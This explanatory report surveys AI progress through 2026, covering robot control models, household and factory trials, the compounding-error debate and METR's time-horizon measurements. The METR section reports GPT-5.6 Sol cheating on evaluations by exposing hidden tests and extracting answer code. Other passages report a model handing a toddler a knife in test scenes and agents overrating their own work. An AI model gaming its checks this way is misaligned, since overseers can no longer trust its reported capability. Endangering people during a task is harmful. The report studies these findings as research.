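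The earlier training on text and pictures gives the robot knowledge that the demonstrations lack. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* describes a test in which researchers told RT-2 to move a can of Coke to Taylor Swift. The robot picked up the can and moved it towards her photograph, although she did not appear in any of the robot demonstrations.

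In use, the model receives the latest camera images, the written instruction and the positions of the robot's joints. It outputs numbers that specify a short sequence of movements, such as where the gripper should go and how far it should turn. The robot makes those movements, the cameras take new images, and the cycle repeats. The largest version of RT-2 could issue only one to three commands a second. Physical Intelligence, a start-up in San Francisco, made its first model, π0, small enough to produce one second of movement in 73 milliseconds.

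Developers teach these models mainly by imitation. A person operates the robot remotely, often by moving a matching pair of arms, while a computer records the camera images and the movements. Training then adjusts the model's weights so that, given the same images and instruction, its output comes closer to what the person did. With imitation alone, a small error can put the robot in a position no operator recorded, where its next movement is likely to be worse. To reduce this problem, developers also have the robot attempt the task itself and use reinforcement learning to improve the model from the results.

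π0 has 3.3 billion weights, and the largest vision-language-action models in wide use have about 15 billion, whereas estimates for GPT-6 Astra run to trillions. The small models are fast, but they know less and often struggle in new settings. Some researchers have therefore tried a different approach, which *JustRUA* (2026) describes: a general-purpose model with no robot training controls the robot directly. Others combine the two, so that the large model plans and the small one moves the arms.

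### Why hands are harder than wheels

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) points out that a robot crossing a room can be ten centimetres off course without doing any harm. A robot reaching for a glass has to be more accurate, and once it touches the glass, it also has to control its force. The glass slips if the robot squeezes too lightly and breaks if it squeezes too hard, and a camera gives little warning of either.

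People rely on touch to handle objects. Brooks cites research that found about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with about 1,000 at the tip of each finger. He also describes a film from a Swedish laboratory in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetized, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

His main argument is that robots lack the kind of data that made speech recognition, image labelling and language models succeed. Those systems learned from huge collections of recordings, and engineers had already worked out how to record sound, pictures and writing in a form that kept whatever a person needs to understand them. Nobody has done this for touch. Text was also already on the web when developers wanted it, but no comparable store of recorded hand movements exists, let alone one that includes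 the forces.

Brooks therefore thinks that companies are collecting the wrong data. Video shows where the fingers move but not how hard they press. Figure, for example, announced in *Project Go-Big* that it would build a very large dataset of human behaviour with the help of Brookfield, a property company with more than 100,000 homes. Figure also described robots that had learned to navigate rooms from first-person video alone.

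The match experiment is weaker evidence than it looks, because the woman did light the match without feeling in her fingertips, and a robot that took 28 seconds to do so would be acceptable in most homes. However, she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand, and most robots can sense far less. Figure has since added fingertip sensors and palm cameras to the inputs of its newer model, according to *Introducing Helix 02*. That answers the complaint about missing sensors, but it doesn't create a large stock of past recordings to learn from.

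A result from September 2026 counts more directly against Brooks. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that Figure tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 homes where the robots had never trained. The robots completed 56% of trials when the model had first trained on Figure's collection of human behaviour, and 9% when it hadn't, with the other training held constant. If the company's own numbers are right, recordings of people seem to help a lot. But the jobs were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds, so the result doesn't show that video is enough for handling buttons or keys. Brooks quotes his colleague Benjie Holson, who had already identified towel folding as a job that needs little force, little finger control and only one to three centimetres of precision.

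Real trials are also slow. The BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated housework, gives entrants 20,000 demonstrations of 100 tasks, which people recorded by remote control. The demonstrations total 1,950 hours, about a year's full-time work for one person. On real robots, someone also has to reset the scene before the next attempt, for example by unfolding a towel, and hardware fails. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports that in one set of 300 trials with cheap robot arms, 25 ended because an arm overheated.

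### A checklist for robot videos

A video of a robot loading a dishwasher shows that the robot did so once. To judge whether it could do the job in someone's home, a viewer needs to know six other things.

| What to ask | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Did the robot train in this room? | It may have learned one kitchen's layout and nothing about kitchens in general. |
| Has it handled these objects before? | New plates, fabrics or locks may defeat it. |
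| Is a person operating it remotely? | If so, the film shows what the body can do, not what the model can do. |
| How many attempts did the company make? | The film may show the best of fifty. |
| Is the video at normal speed? | Companies often speed up their footage, sometimes tenfold. |
| How many times an hour does a person step in? | The helper's time is part of the cost of the job. |

Physical Intelligence filmed a robot opening a lock with a key. Rivière and Denain noticed that the robot turned the key to the correct angle without looking at the keyhole, which suggests it had trained on those particular locks. The robot was also about five times slower than a person, and its success rate averaged about 52% across the set of challenges that included the key.

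For repetitive work, it helps to turn a success rate into failures per hour. Suppose a robot makes 60 attempts an hour and succeeds 95% of the time:

60 × (1 − 0.95) = 3 failures an hour

That is 24 failures in an eight-hour shift. If each takes a person two minutes to sort out, the robot needs six minutes of help an hour. A factory could have one person look after several such robots, but few people would buy a home robot that needed help every 20 minutes. With a 99.9% success rate, it would fail about once in 17 hours.

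Robots can recover from some failures without human help. DYNA Robotics, an American company, reported that its robot folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with a 99.4% success rate and no human intervention. That means about five bad folds, after which the robot went on to the next napkin. Dropping a glass can do more damage than misfolding a napkin, so the number of interventions and the damage from each failure both matter.

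Errors also accumulate over a long job. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time will finish the whole job only about 60% of the time (0.95^10), unless it can detect and fix its mistakes.

### Simulated housework

BEHAVIOR tests long jobs of this kind, which take several minutes and may require a robot to search different rooms, open containers, pour, wipe or cook. The 2025 challenge used 50 tasks. The winning team, Robot Learning Collective, built its system on π0.5, a later model from Physical Intelligence. The system fully completed 12.4% of the held-out tests, according to BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, and scored 26% with partial credit. Nvidia's team came second, fully completing 11.4%.

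Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) made the winning score famous, but with an error in the description. The report gives robots' success rate as 12% on "real household tasks", compared with 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated manipulation test. eWeek's *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate* traces the lower figure to BEHAVIOR's 12.4%, but BEHAVIOR is also a simulation. The comparison is therefore some evidence of a gap between long household jobs and simpler manipulation, but it doesn't directly measure the gap between simulation and real homes.

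The 12.4% is also from November 2025, and a lot has changed since. The 2026 challenge has 100 tasks and strict rules against inflated results. According to BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), teams may run each test case only once and can't combine the best of several runs into one entry, and the final ranking of the top few teams is based on hidden cases. Speed matters much less, since a robot may take almost 11 hours on the longest task.

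General-purpose models now do well on many simulated tests but still do poorly on BEHAVIOR. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) tested Astra on 12 benchmarks. Astra could first study any available demonstrations and write notes and programs from them. With up to ten times the usual number of steps, it reached 81.9% on RoboDojo, a set of tabletop tasks, and 87.3% on DexJoCo, which uses robot hands with fingers. The extra steps roughly tripled success on RoboDojo because Astra could detect a failed grasp and try again. BEHAVIOR was one of the two benchmarks with the lowest success rates. Astra often lost track of what it had already done.

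In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (25 November 2026), Artificial Analysis tested nine general-purpose models on controlling a simulated humanoid with three-fingered hands. Each model had five practice runs per task and kept only its notes and code, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 scored runs, including every scored run of the toy piano, abacus and conveyor part-fitting tasks.

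The models did much worse at housework. Across 90 runs, the nine models put five dishes in the dishwasher rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. They struggled mostly with grasping. Laurente-Ticong notes in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that every model that put a box on a shelf did so by pressing it between the robot's palms. In a separate test with a fragile dish, seven of the nine models broke it at least once, despite a warning in the instructions.

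### Independent tests on real robots

In September 2026, Robocurve, an American company that runs public tests of robot models, had three models control the same cheap pair of robot arms. It assigned dangerous tasks, such as putting a screwdriver in a toaster, to see whether the models would refuse. The trials in which a model attempted the task still measure skill. Astra completed 60 of its 97 attempts, Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80, and MolmoAct2, a specialized vision-language-action model from the Allen Institute for AI, completed 6 of 71. Robocurve published every trial with video, so it does much better than most companies on the checklist.

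MolmoAct2's result also shows that a simulated score guarantees little. An earlier version, MolmoAct, had scored 86% on LIBERO, a well-known simulated test. Eight days before the toaster trials, MolmoAct2 had completed none of 100 attempts on StationeryBench, another Robocurve test.

Astra's main weakness is speed. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), by a team at the robot maker Galbot, reports that half a minute of simulated walking took 250 calls to the model, averaging about 40 seconds each. The simulator stood still for those 2.8 hours, but a real robot can't pause in the middle of a step. Astra also struggled in the study to coordinate several fingers on an object in the hand.

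*Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* also covers eight real robot setups, including single and paired arms, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra did well at picking things up from a table and sometimes moved a camera to get a better view. It did worse with soft objects, precise contact and long tasks. Extra attempts had raised its scores in simulation but helped much less on real robots, because mechanical and safety limits restrict how many times a real arm can retry.

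### What the robot companies have shown

Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and Generalist have all moved from repeating one trained task towards handling new ones. In *π0.5* (2025), Physical Intelligence called this the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility. Its next model, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items in a home it hadn't trained in. The company reports 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans, which took at least ten times as long as a person would. It has also released videos of its robots making coffee and folding boxes in a chocolate factory, though Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* advises considerable skepticism about such videos.

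Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5 plugged cables into the front of a computer and pulled them out. Another of the company's robots laced a shoe at about a quarter of human speed. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Google's Gemini 4 Argon more recently taught a humanoid to play cornhole, a game of throwing beanbags at a hole in a board. Throwing a beanbag takes good timing, but the fingers have very little to do after the release.

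Generalist presented GEN-1.5 in August. It may be the most interesting of the new models because it can learn a task from a single human demonstration. In one test, it had to put a block into a bowl covered with a sheet of paper, and it removed the paper without being told to. Generalist's chief executive, Pete Florence, takes such behaviour as a sign that physical data is now producing real generalization. But a day after the announcement, Robocurve found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 could also do the job, so it too can evidently work out that the paper is in the way. Opus 5 took seven minutes, which is too slow to be useful, compared with seven seconds for a specialized model.

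Rivière and Denain, of the research group Epoch AI, rated this kind of evidence task by task in February 2026. They rated laundry folding and bedroom tidying as "validated in lab", one step below a pilot with real users. Kitchen cleaning, plant watering and taking out the trash were a step lower, and cooking was at the bottom. They found that companies rarely tested their robots on new objects or in new places, and advised readers not to assume that a robot can handle either until someone has demonstrated it. Their ratings predate Helix 2.5, GEN-1.5 and Astra.

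### Robots in paid work

NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, is the robot that comes closest to contradicting LeCun and Marcus. Salvador reports that buyers can pre-order it for $20,000 or subscribe for $499 a month, and that 1X promised its first American deliveries for 2026. 1X says NEO arrives with "basic autonomy" and that owners can book a remote expert to supervise harder jobs. The order page describes the company's plans, so we can't use it to determine how many robots are working in homes or how often an expert takes over.

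Figure's best-documented job was at BMW's plant in South Carolina, where BMW says a Figure 02 robot spent ten months in 2025 placing sheet-metal parts for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. A 95% success rate at that pace would mean nearly four failures an hour, so the real rate was probably higher, but the published numbers measure output, not failures. BMW also added safety barriers and improved the plant's 5G coverage. Sacra's *Figure AI*, a profile for investors, reports that 40 of the newer Figure 03 robots are at the same plant. If that is right, BMW presumably found the pilot worthwhile, but neither BMW's published account nor Figure's own results confirm it.

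Tesla has made the largest promises but offers less evidence to check. Elon Musk has said Optimus could bring in $30 trillion in revenue. The demonstration that Rivière and Denain assessed took place in a training warehouse, where Optimus picked up a trash bag and dropped it into an outdoor bin. It didn't take the bag out of an indoor bin, close the bag or carry it anywhere.

Chinese makers may be further along in factories. The battery company CATL uses humanoids to plug connectors into battery packs and claims 99% reliability at human speed. The connectors hang on flexible cables that twist and sag, which makes the job much harder than moving boxes. The claim would be impressive if an outsider confirmed it. In June, the robot maker AGIBOT held a contest whose final used its real humanoids. AGIBOT (2026) counts 526 teams from 27 countries but reports only rankings, so even the winning team's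 robot may have failed most of the time.

Non-humanoid robots have the strongest record. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, picks and stows thousands of kinds of goods at close to human speed. Boston Dynamics' Stretch unloads heavy boxes from containers. Based on interviews with roboticists, Rivière and Denain put reliability in such warehouse work above 99%. DYNA says its robot folded more than 200,000 towels for ten commercial clients in three months, with 99% accepted. In each case the customer keeps the surroundings stable and the range of movements small, which isn't possible in a family kitchen.

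### Progress in 2026, and where the failures come from

Robot forecasts have a poor record. Bhamidipaty and colleagues quote a Wall Street analyst who told *Time* in 1983 that the real market for personal robots was ten years away. *Scientific American* reports that in March 2025 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which sells chips for robots, called general robots a "few-years-away problem". But optimists now have better evidence than promises, because several tests have compared older and newer systems under similar conditions.

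| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robocurve: putting a block in a bowl, real arm | Claude Fable 5: 5% | GPT-6 Astra: 95% |
| Artificial Analysis: simulated humanoid, score out of 100 | GPT-6 Astra: 46.1 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 71.0 |
| Artificial Analysis: same test | Claude Fable 5.1: 29.1 | Claude Fable 5.2: 57.5 |
| Figure: housework in 30 unfamiliar homes | Without human-behaviour data: 9% | With it: 56% |

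OpenAI and Anthropic released the models in the first three rows within a few months of each other. In July 2026 the best general-purpose model in Anthropic's tests succeeded on only 5.5% of LIBERO tasks. By October Astra was close to perfect on harder versions of LIBERO, although it could study demonstrations and take more steps. Brooks's forecast rests on decades of slow progress in robot hands. The software has stopped following that pattern, but Brooks says nobody has yet made jointed fingers strong and durable enough for real industrial use.

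A robot's failure isn't always the fault of its language model. The robot's fingers may be too weak, it may have no sense of touch, the model's reply may come too late, or the software between model and motor may be clumsy. Robocurve tested the effect of the software by asking Astra to stand three bottles upright with real arms, first with the original controls and then with tools that let it adjust the speed and send several commands at once. Successes rose from five out of ten to ten out of ten, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4. Laurente-Ticong explains that the model was the same in both tests.

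*VICTR* (2026), a November paper on robots that learn from examples, comes to a similar view of Astra. Its pilot study found that Astra always picked out the right objects and understood directions in space, even on an unfamiliar robot, and that physical execution was the bottleneck. This is some evidence against LeCun's view, which blames the lack of capable robots on the models' poor understanding. However, the pilot was small and reported these observations only as an impression.

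In other tests, the model was clearly at fault. In late 2025 Andon Labs put language models in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner, so they did not have to control hands. Jacobs reports in *LLMs tried to run a robot in the real world* that the best model completed 40% of the office errands, compared with 95% for people. Newer models do better, but *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* describes Astra leaving a refrigerator open and failing to tell whether a step had worked. Bhamidipaty and colleagues found that Claude models often misread their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot. In scenes designed to provoke mistakes, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.

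### Homes, factories and Brooks's ten years

LeCun's ten-year-old is a better standard than the house cat, because a ten-year-old can do the household jobs people want robots to do. The relevant measure is the share of ordinary household jobs that a robot finishes without a remote operator in a home it has never trained in. By that measure, the claim *holds* as of December 2026. The best published result is Figure's 56%, from the company's own test of three kinds of job. A ten-year-old can tidy a living room, and could also do the laundry that all nine models failed to do in simulation.

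Marcus's forecast about home humanoids *holds* for 2026 too, unless 1X has delivered far more robots than anyone has reported. For manipulation in general, the claim *holds in a weaker form*. Robots pick goods in warehouses and fold towels for paying customers, and a general-purpose model can now move objects around a table with a simple gripper. The claim still holds for work with fingers, soft materials and unfamiliar rooms.

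Brooks's ten years run until 2035, so nobody can fully judge his forecast yet. It could be proved wrong sooner if CATL or BMW showed that their humanoids save money after maintenance and supervision costs. For home robots, the most useful evidence would be a repeat of Figure's 30-home test by an outside group that chose the homes and tasks, filmed every attempt and counted each time a person intervened.

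## Measuring how long a task an agent can finish

LeCun argues that errors add up over a language model's answer as they do over a robot's ten-step job, and that language models therefore can't produce anything both long and correct. At a New York University debate in March 2023, he showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, adding each one to the text it continues, so an early mistake can affect everything after it.

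### LeCun's argument

Suppose each new token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

If the model is right 99% of the time at each step, its chance of a fully correct answer falls to about 50% after 70 steps (0.99^70 = 0.495) and below 1% after 500. LeCun accepts that training can reduce the error rate at each step, but not that it can remove the problem.

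Seventy tokens is about 50 words, and models often write correct programs many times that length. So either e is far below 1% or the formula leaves something out.

The formula also allows for very fast progress. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange it to give the number of steps a model can complete at a chosen success rate s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − e)

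| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 690 | 220 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,900 | 2,200 | 100 |

Improving accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny gain on a test of short questions, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. The table also shows how much a higher required success rate shortens the feasible task. A model with 99.9% accuracy per step can manage 690 steps if it must succeed in at least half its attempts, but only 10 if it must succeed in at least 99% of them.

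The formula assumes that errors are independent, with the same error rate at every step, and that the model never recovers from an error. LeCun has been open about the first assumption. The news site PPC Land quotes a version of the slide that includes the words "assuming independence of errors", and Sawtell-Rickson (2025), in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?*, recalls that LeCun called this a strong assumption in his 2024 interview with Lex Fridman.

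Dropping the second assumption changes the result. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, proposes comparing the formula with a model in which an agent can recover after going off track. Suppose that at each step the agent has a 1% chance of going off track if it is on track, and a 10% chance of recovering if it is not. In the long run it will be on track 91% of the time (0.10 / 0.11), however long the task is. Miranda gives no results from real systems, but the example shows why even a small chance of recovery at each step can matter more than a low error rate.

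### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested the first assumption with a task that required no planning and no outside knowledge. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3 with 32 billion weights, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50% until turn 69. The error rate rose as the task went on, whereas people usually get better at a repetitive task with practice.

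The cause could have been that the text was getting longer or that it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong answers, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With a fully correct history, the largest models were still almost perfect. The more errors the researchers inserted, the worse the models did, and making the models larger didn't help. They call this self-conditioning. It makes some sense in a system trained to continue text, because a record full of wrong sums is most likely to continue with another wrong one.

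So errors weren't independent, and the results were worse than LeCun's formula predicts. But the effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every previous answer was wrong. The researchers suggest two reasons. This training may reward getting the task right more than continuing the text, and the models' reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers.

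Reasoning also made much longer runs possible within a single turn. The researchers measured the longest sum each model could get right at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3, which answered directly, couldn't manage more than six numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and GPT-5 managed 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result implies about one error in 10,000 steps. That was impressive for 2025, but adding numbers is much simpler than real work, where an agent has many possible actions and several may be reasonable.

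### Checking and retrying

If a check catches an agent's mistake, the agent can retry the step instead of failing the task. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps, a check catches nine out of ten of those mistakes, and the agent then retries the step once. The error rate falls to about 0.11%, and the length of task the agent can finish half the time rises from about 70 steps to more than 600. This only works if the check is good and the retry has a fair chance of succeeding.

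Sinha and colleagues found that asking models to verify their own answers didn't fully remove self-conditioning, the tendency to make more mistakes when earlier ones are in the context. Taking a majority vote among several answers lengthened the runs only slightly. Deleting earlier turns helped because the model could no longer read its old mistakes, but an agent on a real job often needs its history.

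Outside checks are more promising because they can catch errors the model misses. A programmer's tests either pass or fail, and a robot's camera can show that a cup is still on the table. In the simulated robot tests, extra steps to retry failed grasps roughly tripled Astra's success on RoboDojo. But retries can't help with a task that is beyond the agent, and METR's results suggest there are many such tasks.

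### How METR measures length

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length in human working time instead of steps. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in those fields. It then takes the geometric mean of their successful times, so if one person needs two hours and another needs eight, the task counts as four hours long. When it has no reliable time for a task, it uses an estimate.

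An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, with human time on a logarithmic scale:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / T₅₀)^b)

Here t is the human time for the task, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. T₅₀ is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve. With b = 0.77, for example, it is about a sixth of the 50% horizon.

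The hours in a 12-hour horizon measure how long the work would take somebody new to the job, such as a freelancer. An experienced employee might need much less time. The horizon doesn't measure how long the agent works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had a 50% horizon of 3.5 minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour in early 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026. In May 2026, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, which is about eight doublings from GPT-4's horizon in three years.

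### The limits of the task set

METR warned with its May result that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model can do nearly every task in the set, there are very few failures from which to estimate the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%.

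How long the tasks take humans is also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, varied the assumptions about these times and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The growth rate is therefore better established than any single horizon.

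Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 models and found that tasks taking a person two minutes were almost as difficult for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. A model could therefore get from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This made some of the growth after GPT-4 easier, but not the later growth from one hour to 12 hours.

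METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same harness. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Sol's 50% horizon depends almost entirely on how METR counts such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
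|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Leaving the attempts out removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, so the middle interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. For someone who wants the work done, 11.3 hours is the fairest value, since an exploit doesn't produce a working program. It may still understate what Sol could have done without exploits.

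METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. The older time horizons come mainly from work that software can check, so they probably overstate how long a task an agent can finish in other fields.

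### Ord's half-life

The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons gives another way to test LeCun's argument. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute of human working time. Its success rate would then fall like the radioactivity of a sample:

P(success) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The ratio between the two horizons is also the same for every agent:

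T₈₀ / T₅₀ = ln(0.8) / ln(0.5) = 0.322

The model fitted early results quite well. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 and 15 minutes, and their ratio of 0.25 was within the margin of error. Ord took the fit as a sign that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents weren't good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

Later models fell further below the predictions of Ord's model. On METR's first set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, so Ord's model predicts an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR measured 27 minutes. The gap is smaller on METR's current set, but the measured 80% horizon is still below the prediction for all three models in the table below. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reproduces the values for the current set.

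In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits Gus Hamilton with a better model, which adds one number, k:

P(success) = (1/2)^((t / T₅₀)^k)

The chance of failure per minute is constant if k is 1 and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI agents, which makes the 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon.

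| Model, current task set | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted with constant rate | Predicted with k = 0.6 | Measured (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 95 min | 44 min | 49 min (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 114 min | 54 min | 66 min (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 232 min | 109 min | 70 min (27–170) |

The intervals for the first two models are wide enough to include the constant-rate prediction, so neither result would be decisive by itself. Hamilton's stronger evidence is that k was significantly below 1 for every model he examined. Ord had expected Opus 4.5 to have an unusually low k because of the large gap between its two horizons, and he is still puzzled that it didn't, perhaps because there is so little data on any one model.

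### Why failures come early

Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can explain a falling failure rate more simply than agents getting more careful as they work. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of failing in each hour of one kind of task and a 1% chance in each hour of another. If it attempts equal numbers of both, about 26% of its attempts fail in the first hour, 17% of the remaining ones fail in the second and 11% in the third. The agent hasn't improved. The rate falls because attempts at the hard tasks tend to fail sooner, so most of the remaining attempts are at easy ones.

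METR's results fit this explanation well. GPT-5 had a horizon of a little over two hours, and METR looked at its repeated attempts at tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success on 98% of tasks. With GPT-5's pattern of results, the agent would never succeed on more than about two-thirds of the tasks, however many times it tried. A large share of the failures therefore come from something the agent can't do, and retrying in the same way won't change that. Some short tasks also require abilities the agent lacks, so tasks have to be very short before it succeeds on 80% of them.

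OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides a rough check outside METR's tasks. It estimates that in October, OpenAI's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length squares the success rate, so 46% should have fallen to 21%. With k = 0.6, it should have fallen to 31%, which is much closer to the estimated 35%. The March figures were 23% for the shorter tasks and 13% for the longer ones, where a constant failure rate would give 5% and k = 0.6 would give 11%.

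These are the company's own estimates, but they show that success varies widely with the kind of task. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Naam adds in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon on OpenAI's real tasks grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would suggest.

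### Which part of the argument survives

As of December 2026, the argument that compounding errors prevent language models from completing long tasks is *overtaken*. Error rates have fallen far enough for runs of thousands of steps, reasoning models can ignore their earlier mistakes, and agents with a good way to check their work can repair them. Success also falls more slowly on long tasks than the argument's formula predicts. LeCun was right that training can't bring the error rate to zero, but models can complete long tasks without that.

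At high success rates the argument *holds in a weaker form*. Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours at 50% success and 70 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. Opus 4.6's 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes with a constant failure rate and less than 40 seconds with k = 0.6. Ord calls the 99% horizons deeply uncertain, since two curves that fit METR's data about equally well give values that differ by a factor of 20. Any of these values would be far too short for an agent to do a day's work unchecked.

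The human comparison is weaker than it should be. In the original study, METR's contractors succeeded only about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, and Hamilton's fit gives them a k of 0.37. Taken literally, that makes their 80% horizon about four minutes, which is shorter than the agents'. But the contractors were unfamiliar with the tasks, and combining people of different ability can lower k, just as combining tasks of different difficulty can. An employee doing familiar work would be a fairer standard and would presumably do much better.

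If the 50% horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, as METR estimates it has since 2023, and k stays at 0.6, the 99% horizon will reach any given length more than three and a half years after the 50% horizon does.

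## Where agents break down in extended real work

METR's longest time horizons come mostly from tasks with a clear goal and a result that software can check. A lot of paid work has neither. For example, a client who orders an advertisement may not know what she wants until she sees a draft, and her business partner may then want something else. The product may be renamed halfway through the project. Software can't check whether the finished film is good, and someone may have to reopen the project files months later to make a new version. No trial reproduces all of these conditions, but several reproduce some of them.

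### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that professionals, mostly freelancers on Upwork, had already completed. The agent received the client's brief and files and had to deliver finished work, such as an animated advertisement, a floor plan or a data analysis. The median project had taken the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. Three people compared the agent's work with the professional's and decided by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it.

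In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. Most of those were cheap, and together they were worth $1,720 of the full set's $143,991. Across all the agents, about 46% of deliveries were poor quality, 36% were incomplete and 18% had corrupt or unusable files. Some deliveries had more than one of these problems. Some videos were eight seconds long instead of the eight minutes the client had ordered.

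The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports much better results from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 completed 15.8% of the projects, Opus 4.8 completed 8.3% and GPT-5.5 completed 6.3%. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5, based on 218 of the 240 projects.) Part of the improvement probably came from the harness, which now gave agents up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs. It also included a second agent to criticize their work, because agents tended to overrate their own work.

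These scores are far below what METR's horizons might suggest. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours on METR's tasks, but it completed only 4.2% of the freelance projects. Length doesn't seem to be the reason, since models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. That pattern is rough, though, because there were so few successes. Models can take minutes to finish some digital art or coding jobs that would take a person hours, but they can't reliably transcribe music.

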